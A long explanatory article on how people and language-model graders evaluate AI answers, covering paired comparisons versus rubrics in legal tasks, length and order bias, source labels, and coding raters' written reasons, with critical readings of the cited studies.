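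Fifty-one lawyers did the tasks in random order, skipping any outside their field, and alternated between the two methods. On one task, a lawyer scored three documents, one from each level, with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. On the next, the lawyer compared that task's three documents in pairs and chose the better one in each of the three pairs. The study produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

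| Measure | Pairs | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgements that match the intended order (win rate) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlation compares the intended order of the three levels with a single ranking pooled from all the lawyers' judgements on a task. With three levels and no ties, it can take only four values: 1 for the right order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, −0.5 if the top level has moved to the bottom or the bottom level to the top with the other two still in order, and −1 for the reverse order. Random rankings average 0. The table gives the average over the 30 tasks.

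The win rate is the share of individual judgements in which a lawyer preferred the document from the higher level, or gave it the higher rubric score, with tied scores counting as half. Random choices would give 50%.

Paired comparisons led by 0.76 on the first measure and by only 13 percentage points on the second, mainly because pooling magnifies small advantages. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer is right 66.9% of the time, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 93% of the time, but at 54.2% this falls to about 64%. The real results were close to these figures, with pooled choices putting two levels in the right order on 83% to 97% of tasks and average rubric scores doing so on 53% to 60%.

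The rank correlation therefore suits a benchmark that combines many lawyers' votes, but it is little guide to how reliable any one vote is. The win rate is more relevant to a firm that asks a single lawyer which of two drafts is better, and it implies a wrong answer about a third of the time. Two lawyers who compared the same levels on the same task favoured the same level in only 55.3% of cases. Independent votes that were right 66.9% of the time would agree about as often (0.669² + 0.331², or 55.7%).

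The rubrics in this study seem to have left out some of what makes a document better, which collecting more scores cannot correct. When Yang and colleagues compared documents from different levels criterion by criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. When an excellent and a good document got different points, the excellent one had more in only 55% of cases. In five rubrics the team examined, 80% of the items matched one of the six qualities in Claude's instructions, but mostly completeness, so a more precise or nuanced document would have gained little. Rubrics with more items on precision and nuance might have done better, so the result does not count against rubrics in general.

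### Quality levels made by instruction

Yang and colleagues built the quality levels into the documents because defining quality by either method would have favoured that method. The drawback is that Claude's instructions, not a lawyer, determine which document counts as better. When the team checked that the levels differed, a lawyer with more than 30 years' experience found the variation realistic, and GPT-5.4 chose the excellent document over the good one in 69 of 100 pairs. Other ways of creating the levels produced agreement as high as 90%, but the team rejected them because the comparisons might have been too easy. Some documents labelled "good" may therefore have been better than the "excellent" ones they were paired with, and a lawyer who said so would have been marked wrong.

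Lawyers with up to seven years' experience chose the intended winner about 74% of the time, compared with 56% for those with 20 years or more. The most senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference may be partly chance. If the difference is real, lawyers may come to value things that the instructions did not vary, such as brevity. That seems more likely than lawyers getting worse at recognising good work.

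The six qualities also rose and fell together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but unclear. The team had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs of documents with mixed qualities, and it again did better with pairs than with rubrics (58% versus 45%). No lawyers judged those documents.

The biggest limitation is that the higher-level document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons. Always choosing the longer document would therefore have matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers did.

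### The automated graders

Yang and colleagues gave the same two tasks to eight language models. All eight matched the intended order more often with pairs than with rubrics. Their win rates with pairs ranged from 59.9% for GPT-5.4 to 89.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus scored far above the lawyers' 66.9%, but simply counting words would have scored higher still, so the result does not show that Opus is a better judge of legal work. An earlier Claude model also wrote the documents, which may have helped Opus recognise what the instructions had changed.

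With rubrics, GPT-5.4 tended to rank the levels the wrong way round (a rank correlation of −0.25). Its average scores show why:

| Level | Points awarded | Points deducted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The excellent documents earned 0.9 more points than the intermediate ones but lost 1.1 more in deductions, perhaps because a longer document contains more to object to. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 ranked the excellent document above the intermediate one on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing the lawyers' deductions made little difference.

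GPT-5.4-mini's ranking of the levels matched the lawyers' more closely than the larger GPT-5.4's did, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.38 when both models compared pairs. The team also predicted each grader's choices from word count, readability, lists and headings alone. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.67 for the lawyers and 0.57 for GPT-5.4. The lawyers and the smaller model may have agreed partly because both responded to how a document looked, so the closer match may not mean that the smaller model understood the law better.

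### What a choice leaves out

A choice between two answers does not show whether either is good enough to use. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, examined this with data from more than 736 clinicians, who had made 26,804 blinded choices between answers from 13 models. The clinicians had also scored answers from −2 to 2 on qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness. About 5,170 comparisons had everything needed to set a clinician's choice against the same clinician's scores:

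| Score of the chosen answer | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the rejected answer's | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, but the table supports a narrower conclusion. When the two answers differed in harmlessness score, the clinicians chose the one scored as less harmful 93% of the time. That figure may be too high, because a clinician who liked an answer overall may have scored it higher on every scale. The main problem is that one answer still won in the 42% of comparisons where the harmlessness scores were equal, and readers can't tell from the vote whether both answers were safe or both were dangerous.

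The team also found that length, clarity and completeness together explained the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (0.588 against 0.551 on a measure of fit where 0 means no explanatory power). It calls the first group surface features, which is fair for length but not for completeness, since a missing warning in medicine can lead to injury. The two groups overlap heavily in what they explain, because all the features together reached only 0.731.

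In other fields too, people pick a winner when both answers are bad. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, human raters did so in 53% of the comparisons where they had found invented content in both answers.

Scores, by contrast, can miss preferences that votes reveal. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset for training language models, compared answers that already had helpfulness scores on a five-point scale. When two answers had the same score, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This is a good reason to collect both votes and scores.

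### Which answer people see first

The effect of order on human raters depends on how the answers are shown. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had 94 people rate paired chatbot answers from 1 to 100. The answers in each pair appeared one after the other, in an order balanced across raters. The second answer scored about 2.6 points higher than the first (confidence interval 0.6 to 4.7). When a rater preferred one of two written answers, the average gap between them was 42 points, so order probably decided only close comparisons.

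The annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* also favoured the second answer, by 5.1 percentage points. Stronger models may have supplied the second answer more often, so this preference may not be position bias.

People seem more likely to choose answers near the top of a long list. In August 2009, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange stopped listing equally rated answers from oldest to newest and began shuffling them. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used the change as a natural experiment. An older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it came first than when the order was random, and this advantage grew with the number of answers. Many visitors presumably stopped reading before the end, which is less of a concern when raters have to read only two answers.

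Reading one text closely before seeing the others can also make raters less likely to choose it. In an experiment reported in *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), readers answered detailed questions about one version of a research summary before they saw two alternatives. They then chose the version they had studied only 22% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. They may have noticed faults in it that they had no time to find in the others.

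Another test is to repeat a comparison with the answers swapped. *PARIKSHA* did this for 10% of its pairs, and more than 90% of the human verdicts stayed the same. Not all of the changes were due to position bias, because people sometimes change their minds even when the order stays the same. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to repeat other pairs without swapping them.

Random order stops position from favouring one chatbot on average, but it does not improve the individual votes. Suppose chatbot A would win 75% of comparisons on merit alone, but raters judge only 80% of pairs on merit and pick the left-hand answer in the other 20%. With random order, A would win about half of that 20%, so its overall win rate would be about 70%.

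| Where A's answer appears | Calculation | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the left | 0.8 × 75% + 20% | 80% |
| Always on the right | 0.8 × 75% | 60% |
| Random | Average of the two | 70% |

With random order, A's lead is 40 points instead of 50, because a fifth of the votes contain no information about quality. Detecting the smaller lead takes about 56% more votes (1 / 0.8² ≈ 1.56).

These uninformative votes also make raters seem to disagree more, since two people who both favour the left will choose different answers if they see them in opposite positions. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that this explains why their Krippendorff's alpha for choices was close to zero. A simpler cause is that they labelled the choices by position, so two people who chose the same answer from opposite positions counted as disagreeing. Labelling the choices by answer would avoid this.

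The same team prefers scores to votes partly because analysts can correct scores for order afterwards. Analysts can also correct votes for the average effect of order by adding a position term to the Bradley-Terry model, much as sports rankings allow for home advantage. Neither correction shows which individual judgements depended on position.

### Changing the length

The clearest way to test for length bias is to lengthen an answer without making it more correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, an experiment with 179 people. A model chose its answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question, then wrote explanations for it that varied in how certain they sounded and came in three lengths. Participants read an explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Longer explanations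 made them more confident, although the extra length did not improve accuracy. Participants were judging whether to trust a single answer rather than choosing between two, but the same tendency would favour the longer answer in a comparison.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length by reversing which document in each pair was longer. They kept the excellent document and had Claude write a new version of its rival. If the excellent document had 2,000 words and its rival 1,000, the new rival would have about 3,000. Twelve of the original lawyers returned and made 300 choices. The excellent documents had won 70.3% of the original comparisons but won only 43.7% of the new ones, so the lawyers now preferred the supposedly worse document more often than not.

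The earlier estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the better documents' advantage comes from a simple model of these two figures:

win rate before = 50% + quality + length

win rate after = 50% + quality − length

The effect of length is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 percentage points. The other 7.0 points of the original lead are the effect of quality, which here means everything except length. The model implies that the excellent documents would have won 57.0% of the time if the documents had been equally long.

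That is not much more than the rubrics' 54.2%, so length may explain most of the advantage of pairs over rubrics. The comparison is rough, because the 300 choices covered only some of the original pairs and nobody scored the longer documents with rubrics, which may also reward length. The estimate is also uncertain, with a confidence interval of 6% to 57% for the share of the advantage that remains after removing length.

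The experiment also changed more than length. A document three times as long as the original probably covers more points, and may have more headings and lists. In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the higher-level document, almost always the longer one, in 64.0% of pairs with the smallest differences in length and 65.7% of those with the largest. If they were rewarding length itself, bigger differences should have had more effect, although they may have noticed only which document was longer, not by how much.

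Half the participants in Broukhim and colleagues' experiment read the answers, and the other half heard a synthetic voice speak the same words. Longer answers scored higher in both groups, but the increase was about 40% larger for readers, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Readers may have been responding partly to the sight of a long answer, or listeners may have grown impatient because they had to hear each answer to the end.

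The two groups' average scores also favoured the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Many pairs had close scores, and agreement rose when the researchers counted only pairs with larger gaps. Even so, a preference between written answers may not hold for a voice assistant.

### Why a regression can mislead

Many researchers measure the effect of length with a regression, which estimates how scores change as word count rises. An early example, *Performance of Large Language Models in Patient Complaint Resolution* (Yong, 2024), shows that the result can be hard to interpret. It compared ChatGPT's replies to patients' complaints with replies from hospital staff. Depending on the complaint, 87% to 97% of the 188 respondents preferred ChatGPT's replies, which averaged 238 words, compared with 76 for the staff's.

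Each extra word was associated with an increase of 0.015 to 0.019 points on a ten-point scale, or 2.4 to 3.1 points for a difference of 162 words. ChatGPT's median scores were 3 or 4 points higher than the staff's, so length could seem to explain most of its lead.

But when Yong analysed the two sources separately, longer replies scored higher among those written by staff but not among ChatGPT's. Most of the long replies in the combined data presumably came from ChatGPT, so anything else people liked about its replies would also look like an effect of length. The effect among staff replies may not be a bias either, since staff who wrote more may also have dealt with more of the complaint.

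### When length is part of quality

Raters are biased towards length if they reward words that don't help the reader. A sentence on how far a chain can stretch before it needs replacing would improve the short answer to the cyclist with the slipping chain, while a sentence on the history of the bicycle chain would only make it longer. Word count doesn't distinguish useful additions from useless ones, so a statistical adjustment based on it can't either.

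Adjusting for length can remove a real advantage. Suppose two chatbots, A and B, give identical answers, except that A adds a 30-word warning whenever a drug is dangerous in pregnancy, and raters prefer its answers for that reason. An analyst who adjusts for length could attribute A's wins to the 30 extra words and conclude that the chatbots are equally good.

Comparing only answers of similar length can also mislead, because the matched answers may not be typical of either chatbot. If chatbot A usually writes 300 words and chatbot B usually writes 100, the matched pairs will mostly combine A's shortest answers with B's longest. A's short answers may also be mainly those with little content.

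Corrections can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training. For each mathematics problem, the researchers prepared a short correct answer, a long correct answer and a wrong answer. An older reward model chose the correct answer over the wrong one more often when the correct one was long. Some of the newest models instead penalised length. The researchers want length to make no difference when correctness is the same, so that it never leads a model to prefer a wrong answer, but they do not aim for models that ignore length altogether.

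This standard works well in mathematics, where a proof or calculation can be longer without being more correct. It is harder to apply to a legal memo or medical advice, because an answer that leaves out an important exception is both shorter and less correct. Longer answers won more often in the OpenEvidence study, whichever system wrote them, and this could therefore reflect bias, better coverage or both.

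Researchers could separate the effects of length and content by editing answers. They could pad a good answer with repetition and ask raters to choose between the original and the padded version. Any preference for the padded version would be length bias. They could also delete an essential warning and add the same number of words elsewhere, to see whether raters notice what is missing. Without such tests, it is safest to publish results both with and without an adjustment for length, as some public voting sites do for style.

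### Revealing who wrote the text

The research-summary experiment tested how knowing the source affects readers. Akpinar and colleagues recruited 69 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom had or were working towards a doctorate. The researchers used papers from before ChatGPT's release and prepared three versions of each abstract: the human original, the original edited by Llama 3.1, and one Llama wrote from the full paper. They told only about half the readers which version was which.

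Readers who knew the sources chose the edited version 55% of the time. Those who did not know had no clear favourite. The overall figure of 45% implies that they chose the edited version about 34% of the time, almost exactly what chance would give. Disclosure therefore raised its share by roughly 21 percentage points, although the texts were the same.

The blinding seems to have worked. The readers who had to guess were right 35 times out of 98, when chance would give about 33. They identified only 3 of the 33 fully AI-written abstracts. The diabetes specialists could usually tell who had written an answer, but in that study the AI's answers were nearly three times as long as the clinicians'. In the abstract study, the two AI versions followed the same academic conventions and length guideline of 150 to 200 words.

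Readers also rated how far they trusted each abstract, on a scale from −2 to 2:

| Version | Source hidden | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human-written, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| AI-written | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosing the source increases trust, even in fully AI-written abstracts. The table does not support this for those abstracts, where trust hardly changed, from 0.51 to 0.54. The first figure fell just short of statistical significance and the second just reached it, but that does not make them meaningfully different. Trust rose much more for the other two versions, so disclosure may help mainly when it reveals that a person was involved.

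Akpinar and colleagues review earlier experiments, most of which found that an AI label lowers ratings. Zhu and colleagues gave people identical texts with different labels, and those labelled "Human" got far better ratings than those labelled "AI". In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, learning that individuals or organisations had used AI made people trust them less. Experiments that put a false label on an unchanged text give especially strong evidence, because only the label can explain a difference in ratings.

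The preference for AI-edited abstracts does not necessarily contradict these results. "Edited by AI" implies that a human expert did the research and wrote the first draft, whereas "written by AI" does not. All 69 readers had also used language models, and most were positive about them. A label may raise ratings from one group and lower them from another, so researchers cannot correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

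### Overselling and underselling a model

A model's reputation can matter even when people know they are using AI. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, 162 people each used one of six GPT or Claude models to create an image, write a message to a recruiter and invent funny acronyms. Before they started, a third of them read an accurate description of their model on a web page, a third read that they had a stronger model than they did, and a third read that they had a weaker one.

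The description affected people's opinions before they had typed anything. People given an oversold model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for an undersold model, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations, which is usually considered medium to large. On a scale for usefulness and ease of use, the difference was 0.43 standard deviations. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed.

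The remaining gap is more striking than it looks, because the oversold group had a better opinion of its models even though they were generally weaker. Nobody can oversell the strongest model or undersell the weakest, so two-thirds of the people in the oversold group had the weakest model in its family, while two-thirds of those in the undersold group had the strongest.

The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used, and the description of the model had no detectable effect. The researchers also report that changes in people's opinions were related to whether the model had met their expectations (standardised effects of 0.47 and 0.50 on the two scales) but not to how well they had done on the tasks (−0.01 and 0.11). This finding is weaker evidence than the experiment itself. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated at only about 0.30 with human raters'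 scores, which was also how well the human raters agreed with one another. Such a noisy measure of quality would correlate weakly with almost anything. Whether a model met expectations is also an opinion about the model, so a correlation with other opinions is unsurprising.

The descriptions also changed how people used the models. On the acronym task, people whose model was oversold sent more and shorter messages, and the work they submitted was closer to the model's own wording. When raters chat with a model themselves, its name can therefore influence the conversation as well as the score, so hiding the name only at the scoring stage would be too late. Raters who compare finished answers do not have this problem, because the text is the same whatever they believe about its source.

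## Studies that combine scores with written reasons

An experiment on length or order can only test features that researchers already suspect of influencing raters. Asking raters why they preferred an answer may reveal others. A mixed-methods study plans in advance to combine scores with an analysis of the raters' reasons.

### More than a comment box

Many questionnaires end with a box for "any other comments". O'Cathain and Thomas (2004), in *"Any other comments?" Open questions on questionnaires*, suspect that many researchers collect such comments and never analyse them. A few words reveal little about how a person thinks, and counting comments can mislead because only some people write any. O'Cathain and Thomas advise researchers to decide beforehand what kind of data they want. In a chatbot study, researchers could interview a few carefully chosen raters at length, or require a one-sentence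 reason for every vote and count how often each reason appears.

A mixed-methods study also needs integration, a planned point at which researchers bring the numerical and written data together. For example, a team might plan to compare accuracy scores with comments about errors before publishing either, and to have an expert check the answers wherever the two conflict. A paper that reports scores in one section and a few quotations in another has not integrated them. According to *Integrating quantitative and qualitative data and findings when undertaking randomised controlled trials*, researchers at a meeting on the subject concluded that integration rarely happens.

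### Three designs

*Practical Guide to Achieve Rigor and Data Integration in Mixed Methods Research* describes three basic designs. In a convergent design, researchers collect scores and reasons in parallel and then compare them. For example, the three mechanics voted and wrote their comments at the same time. Their reasons were fresh, but nobody could ask them a follow-up question.

In an explanatory sequential design, researchers collect scores first, then interview raters to help explain them. They can use the results to choose whom to interview, such as mechanics who preferred an answer containing wrong advice. By the time of the interview, however, raters may have forgotten why they preferred an answer.

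An exploratory sequential design starts with interviews and uses them to build the rating scales. For example, cyclists might say they hate buying parts they don't need, so the researcher adds a score for unnecessary cost. Interviewing first takes longer, but the scores are more likely to cover what matters to the people who will use the answers.

### Coding the comments

Suppose the researcher extends the bicycle study to 60 questions. Two mechanics compare the answers to each question, one from a brief chatbot, A, and one from a long-winded chatbot, B. She requires a reason for each of the 120 votes and recruits two coders to sort the reasons.

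The coders first read 20 of the comments and draft a codebook. A code is a short label for a reason, such as "too long", and the codebook gives each code a definition, an example and a rule for borderline cases. For example, "wrong advice" might cover any complaint that the advice would fail or cause damage, while a complaint that something is missing is coded "omission". The coders also record which answer a comment is about and whether it is praise or criticism.

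Coders should work without knowing the source or the scores. *Questionnaires in clinical trials* similarly recommends that investigators in drug trials code free-text answers without knowing each patient's treatment. In the bicycle study, an assistant removes the chatbots' names from the comments and replaces "left" and "right" with "answer 1" and "answer 2", numbered at random for each question. Otherwise, a coder who expects chatbot B to be inaccurate might read "not sure about this one" as a complaint about accuracy. Coders will still often be able to tell from the comment which answer the mechanic preferred.

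Each coder then codes the other 100 comments alone. A comment can have several codes, so the researcher calculates agreement for each code separately:

| | "Too long" | "Unnecessary cost" |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders used the code | 24 | 3 |
| Only one coder used it | 9 | 9 |
| Neither used it | 67 | 88 |
| Percentage agreement | 91% | 91% |
| Kappa | 0.78 | 0.35 |

The coders agreed on 91 comments for each code, but kappa is much lower for cost. Between them they marked 12 comments as being about cost, but both marked only three of the same ones. They should define the cost code more precisely and code the comments again before anyone reveals the sources.

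Finally, the researcher links the codes to the votes. Suppose most of the mechanics who called an answer too long also voted against it. This is weak evidence that length decided their votes, because someone who has rejected an answer will naturally find fault with it. A better test uses the other mechanic who judged the same question. If Bruno, who has not seen Amina's comments, tends to vote against the answers she calls too long, her complaint probably reflects something real about those answers.

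### The joint table

Researchers often present the results in a joint display, a table that sets each score beside the related reasons and adds a conclusion drawn from both. *Web-Based Nursing Intervention to Promote Physical Activity Among Older Adults* gives four steps for building one: listing the data, matching scores with reasons, checking the matches, and looking for patterns across the rows. However, the review *Mixed Methods Research on Family Caregiving for Stroke Survivors* found only three studies with such a table.

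The bicycle study might produce this one:

| Quality | Average score (A / B) | Mechanics' comments | Relation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.4 / 3.5 | 31 called B's answer too long; 2 called A's too long | Agreement | A is clearer |
| Completeness | 3.4 / 4.5 | 25 praised B's coverage, but 9 of them doubted that a cyclist would read it all | Expansion | B covers more than some cyclists will read |
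| Accuracy | 4.2 / 4.2 | 12 reported wrong advice from B; 1 reported it from A | Conflict | An expert should check these answers |
| Cost | Not scored | 11 objected that B recommended unnecessary parts | Comments only | The next study should score cost |

Judging by the scores, the chatbots seem equally accurate, but B seems less accurate in the comments. Both can correctly describe the same judgements. If the mechanics gave B a 2 in the 12 cases where they noticed wrong advice, and an average of 4.4 in the other 108, B's overall average would be about 4.2, so the 12 serious errors would have lowered it by only about 0.2 points.

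A mechanic can be wrong about what counts as bad advice, so the comments do not automatically outweigh the scores. The researcher should have someone check the 13 disputed answers against a repair manual. If the complaints are justified, the errors matter more than the equal averages.

### Whether coders need to agree

Some qualitative researchers reject agreement between coders as a test of quality. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed reflexive thematic analysis, in which a researcher interprets the data and her knowledge and assumptions help shape the themes. Another researcher may see a different theme that the data support equally well. On this view, two coders who agree closely may just have trained each other to notice the same obvious features and ignore subtler ones. *Qualitative research reporting in genetic counseling*, a review of published studies, criticises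 authors who mix this tradition's quality checks with those of more measurement-minded research.

The right way to check an analysis of written reasons depends on what it claims. A researcher who reports that raters called B's answers too long in 31 comments implies that someone else would count roughly the same number, so she needs to show that coders agree. If she argues instead that mechanics distrust long answers because such answers seem evasive, she is offering an interpretation, which readers can judge by the comments she cites and how she deals with those that do not fit.

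People can agree moderately well on which interpretations are good, even if they would have written different ones themselves. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), people rated 60 one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. The intraclass correlation was about 0.5 for one rater and 0.74 to 0.78 for the average of three. Most blinded paired studies count the comments, so they should normally report agreement.

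### The comments in the diabetes counselling study

In the study by Guo and colleagues, the AI's answers scored higher than the clinicians' for quality, but specialists raised safety concerns about both equally often. They could explain each concern in writing if they wished:

| | AI's answers | Clinicians' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 432 | 432 |
| Safety flags | 43 | 45 |
| Flags with a written comment | 20 | 3 |
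| Comments on eligibility for a GLP-1 drug | 13 | 2 |
| Comments on taking a medicine | 2 | 1 |
| Comments that the answer missed the question | 2 | 0 |
| Comments on impractical or unsuitable advice | 3 | 0 |

In the comments, most of the explained concerns about the AI involved the British body-weight rule for GLP-1 drugs, which its developers could add to its reference material. The figure of 43 from the flags would not have been enough to identify this remedy.

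The comments do not show that the AI's problems differed from the clinicians'. The specialists explained 47% of their flags on the AI's answers but only 7% of those on the clinicians' answers, and the 42 unexplained flags on the clinicians' answers could concern the same rule or something worse. The specialists could usually tell who had written an answer, and may have been more willing to criticise a machine in writing than a colleague. The AI's longer answers also gave them more specific advice to object to.

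The 15 comments about GLP-1 drugs probably overlap. For diabetes, doctors prescribe these drugs mainly to people with type 2, which only three of the 12 invented patients had. A few specialists may have made the same objection each time the AI repeated a suggestion.

Guo and colleagues recommend caution because the comments were optional, but add that equal numbers of flags are not evidence of equal safety. They are right, but 23 voluntary comments are not good evidence of a difference in safety either. Requiring a one-sentence reason for every flag would have resolved much of this uncertainty with little extra work, since the 88 flags were split among six specialists, who would have written about 15 sentences each.

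### Four ways to score and two ways to explain

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues compared six ways of collecting judgements. Twenty people judged eight answers to one question about why an organisation runs listening tests. Four language models each wrote two of the answers. Each person used one of four scoring methods, could write comments while scoring, and gave an interview afterwards.

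| Scoring method | Task | Average time | Estimated cost of a full study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute rating | Score each text on a five-point scale | 26 minutes | €69 |
| Agreement with a criterion | Say whether each text meets it (yes, no or don't know) | 33 minutes | €1,044 |
| Best-worst scaling | Pick the best and worst of four texts | 38 minutes | €1,170 |
| Paired comparison | Compare every text with every other | 61 minutes | €2,297 |

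The costs differ much more than the times because Popp and colleagues estimated that a full study would need 13 people for absolute ratings and 187 for paired comparisons. They based these estimates on only five people per method, so the 33-fold difference in cost is very uncertain. The paired comparisons were unusually laborious because participants judged all 28 pairs on every quality. Three of the five found the task tedious or exhausting, and some began to skim.

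All four methods ranked GPT-4 first and Mistral 7B last. Paired comparison ranked Luminous Base above Llama 2, while the other three methods ranked it below. Popp and colleagues say that the rankings varied considerably, and some of their published correlations imply larger differences than this one swap. With five people per method, chance could easily explain even the larger differences.

More seriously, the interviews showed that nine of the 20 participants found it hard to judge whether a text was honest. Popp and colleagues had defined honesty as a combination of correctness, relevance, completeness and faithfulness to the source text, but participants associated it with emotion and the author's intentions. They also struggled to tell readability from fluency. All four methods still produced honesty scores, but the scores alone would not have shown that participants were unsure what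 they were scoring. Interviewing a few raters during a pilot would reveal such confusion while researchers can still change the scales.

Popp and colleagues found the interviews more informative than the comments, which participants often wrote only after a reminder. But an interviewer asked everyone planned questions, while the comment box was optional, so this does not show that speech is better than writing. It would be fairer to compare the interviews with required written answers to the same questions.

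### Experts explain their choice between human and AI codes

Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, asked four experts to choose between human and AI codes for 24 interview passages and to give a written reason for every choice. The interviews were about the well-being of software engineers, and two researchers had coded them before a language model did. The experts did not know which codes were which, and chose the set that better captured the meaning and addressed the research question.

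The experts chose the AI's codes in 58 of 95 comparisons (61%). This figure depends heavily on one expert, who chose them in 20 of 23. The other three chose them in 15, 13 and 10 of 24 comparisons each, or 53% altogether. The study is therefore weak evidence that experts in general prefer AI codes.

The written reasons are more informative. The experts praised the AI's codes as clear, specific and sometimes insightful, but complained that the model split experiences into too many fragments. They liked the human codes' breadth and focus on the research question, but found some generic or repetitive.

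Martinez Montes and colleagues suspect that polished wording won the AI some of its votes. In one of their examples, polish and content seem hard to separate. An interviewee said that if the company did anything to promote diversity, it was invisible to them. The two codes for this remark were "Perception on diversity, equity and inclusion" and "Not perceiving DEI initiatives". The second is crisper, but it also includes what the interviewee perceived. A first test of the suspicion would be to count how often each expert mentioned clarity, and how often depth, when choosing the AI's codes.

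In a later stage, the experts scored a new set of AI codes from 1 to 4, this time with the model's explanation of why it had picked each passage. The explanations got the highest average score (3.21), and the balance between literal and underlying meaning got the lowest (2.59). Their feedback included a warning that a persuasive explanation could make a weak code look better than it was. Researchers who want to know how good an answer is should therefore not show raters the model's argument for it.

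### Reasons made up after the choice

People do not always know why they chose something. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned its position. Raters who favour an answer because of where it appears are unlikely to say so in their comments either.

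Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested people's explanations of their choices between chatbot answers. Fifty online participants each judged 20 pairs. After four of these choices, the next page showed the answer that the participant had rejected, presented it as their choice, and asked for a reason. These 200 swaps produced the following explanations:

| What the participant wrote | Share |
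|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the answer they had chosen | 9% |
| A reason that fitted the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| A reason that fitted the swapped answer | 21% |
| A reason too vague to fit either in particular | 35.5% |

One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the participant was then shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

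Wu emphasises that 91% of the swaps went unnoticed, but only about a fifth of the explanations were clearly new reasons for a choice the person had not made. More explanations than that fitted the original choice, so apparently many participants remembered something about it. The swaps were also hard to notice because the answer appeared alone and unlabelled. In most expert studies, both answers stay on the screen, and experts may have firmer reasons than online participants.

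The reason a rater writes down may not be what decided the vote, even when the explanation is fluent. Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping both answers visible and asking raters to note the strengths and faults of each before they vote. They can then test the most common reasons by experiment. For example, if many raters say they chose an answer for its warning about side effects, researchers can remove the warning and see whether the votes change.

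### Selective quotation

A few selected comments can make a pattern look more general than it is. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven students compare 60 pairs of AI-written short stories. The students cast 420 overall votes and wrote 112 optional comments. They barely agreed on which story in a pair was better (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.04). The researchers argue that the students gave different weight to qualities such as engagement and authenticity, and were not careless.

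A table sets the votes on five pairs beside selected comments. On one pair, a reader preferred one story for being straightforward, while another reader preferred the other for its deeper characterisation. Both seem to be thoughtful readers with different tastes.

On the four pairs that split the group, two of the seven readers wrote eight of the ten quoted comments. These two also had the most extreme preferences. One chose the story by the "reasoning" model, which is trained to work through problems before answering, in 80% of pairs, and the other chose it in 37%. Their comments are therefore poor evidence of how the other five readers decided.

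The votes themselves are better evidence that the readers took care. For six of the seven readers, the overall choice matched the vote on one particular quality fairly closely, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.83. Careless clicking would not produce this pattern, but it could also come from readers who first decided which story they liked and then gave it credit for everything else.

Researchers can avoid selective quotation by publishing every comment beside its vote. If that takes too much space, they can choose quotations by a rule fixed in advance, such as two at random for each code, and report how many comments each code covers and how many people wrote them.

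### Language models as coders

Reading thousands of comments is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models to code them. Wu used models to code the 200 explanations, without telling them which participants had noticed the swap. Wu then checked the codes by hand, and three more models reviewed one category and changed 13 codes. The task suited models well because it mostly involved matching a participant's words to one of two texts.

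Coding implied meaning may be harder. Han and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score 60 interpretations of teachers' interviews that people had already rated. It gave 59 of them the top score for coherence, so that score could not separate good interpretations from bad ones. The model also penalised reasonable inferences. When an interviewer exclaimed "oh my god, that's a lot", one interpretation described her as astonished. People gave this an average of 4.89 out of 5, but the model gave it the equivalent of 2 for faithfulness because she had not said so explicitly.

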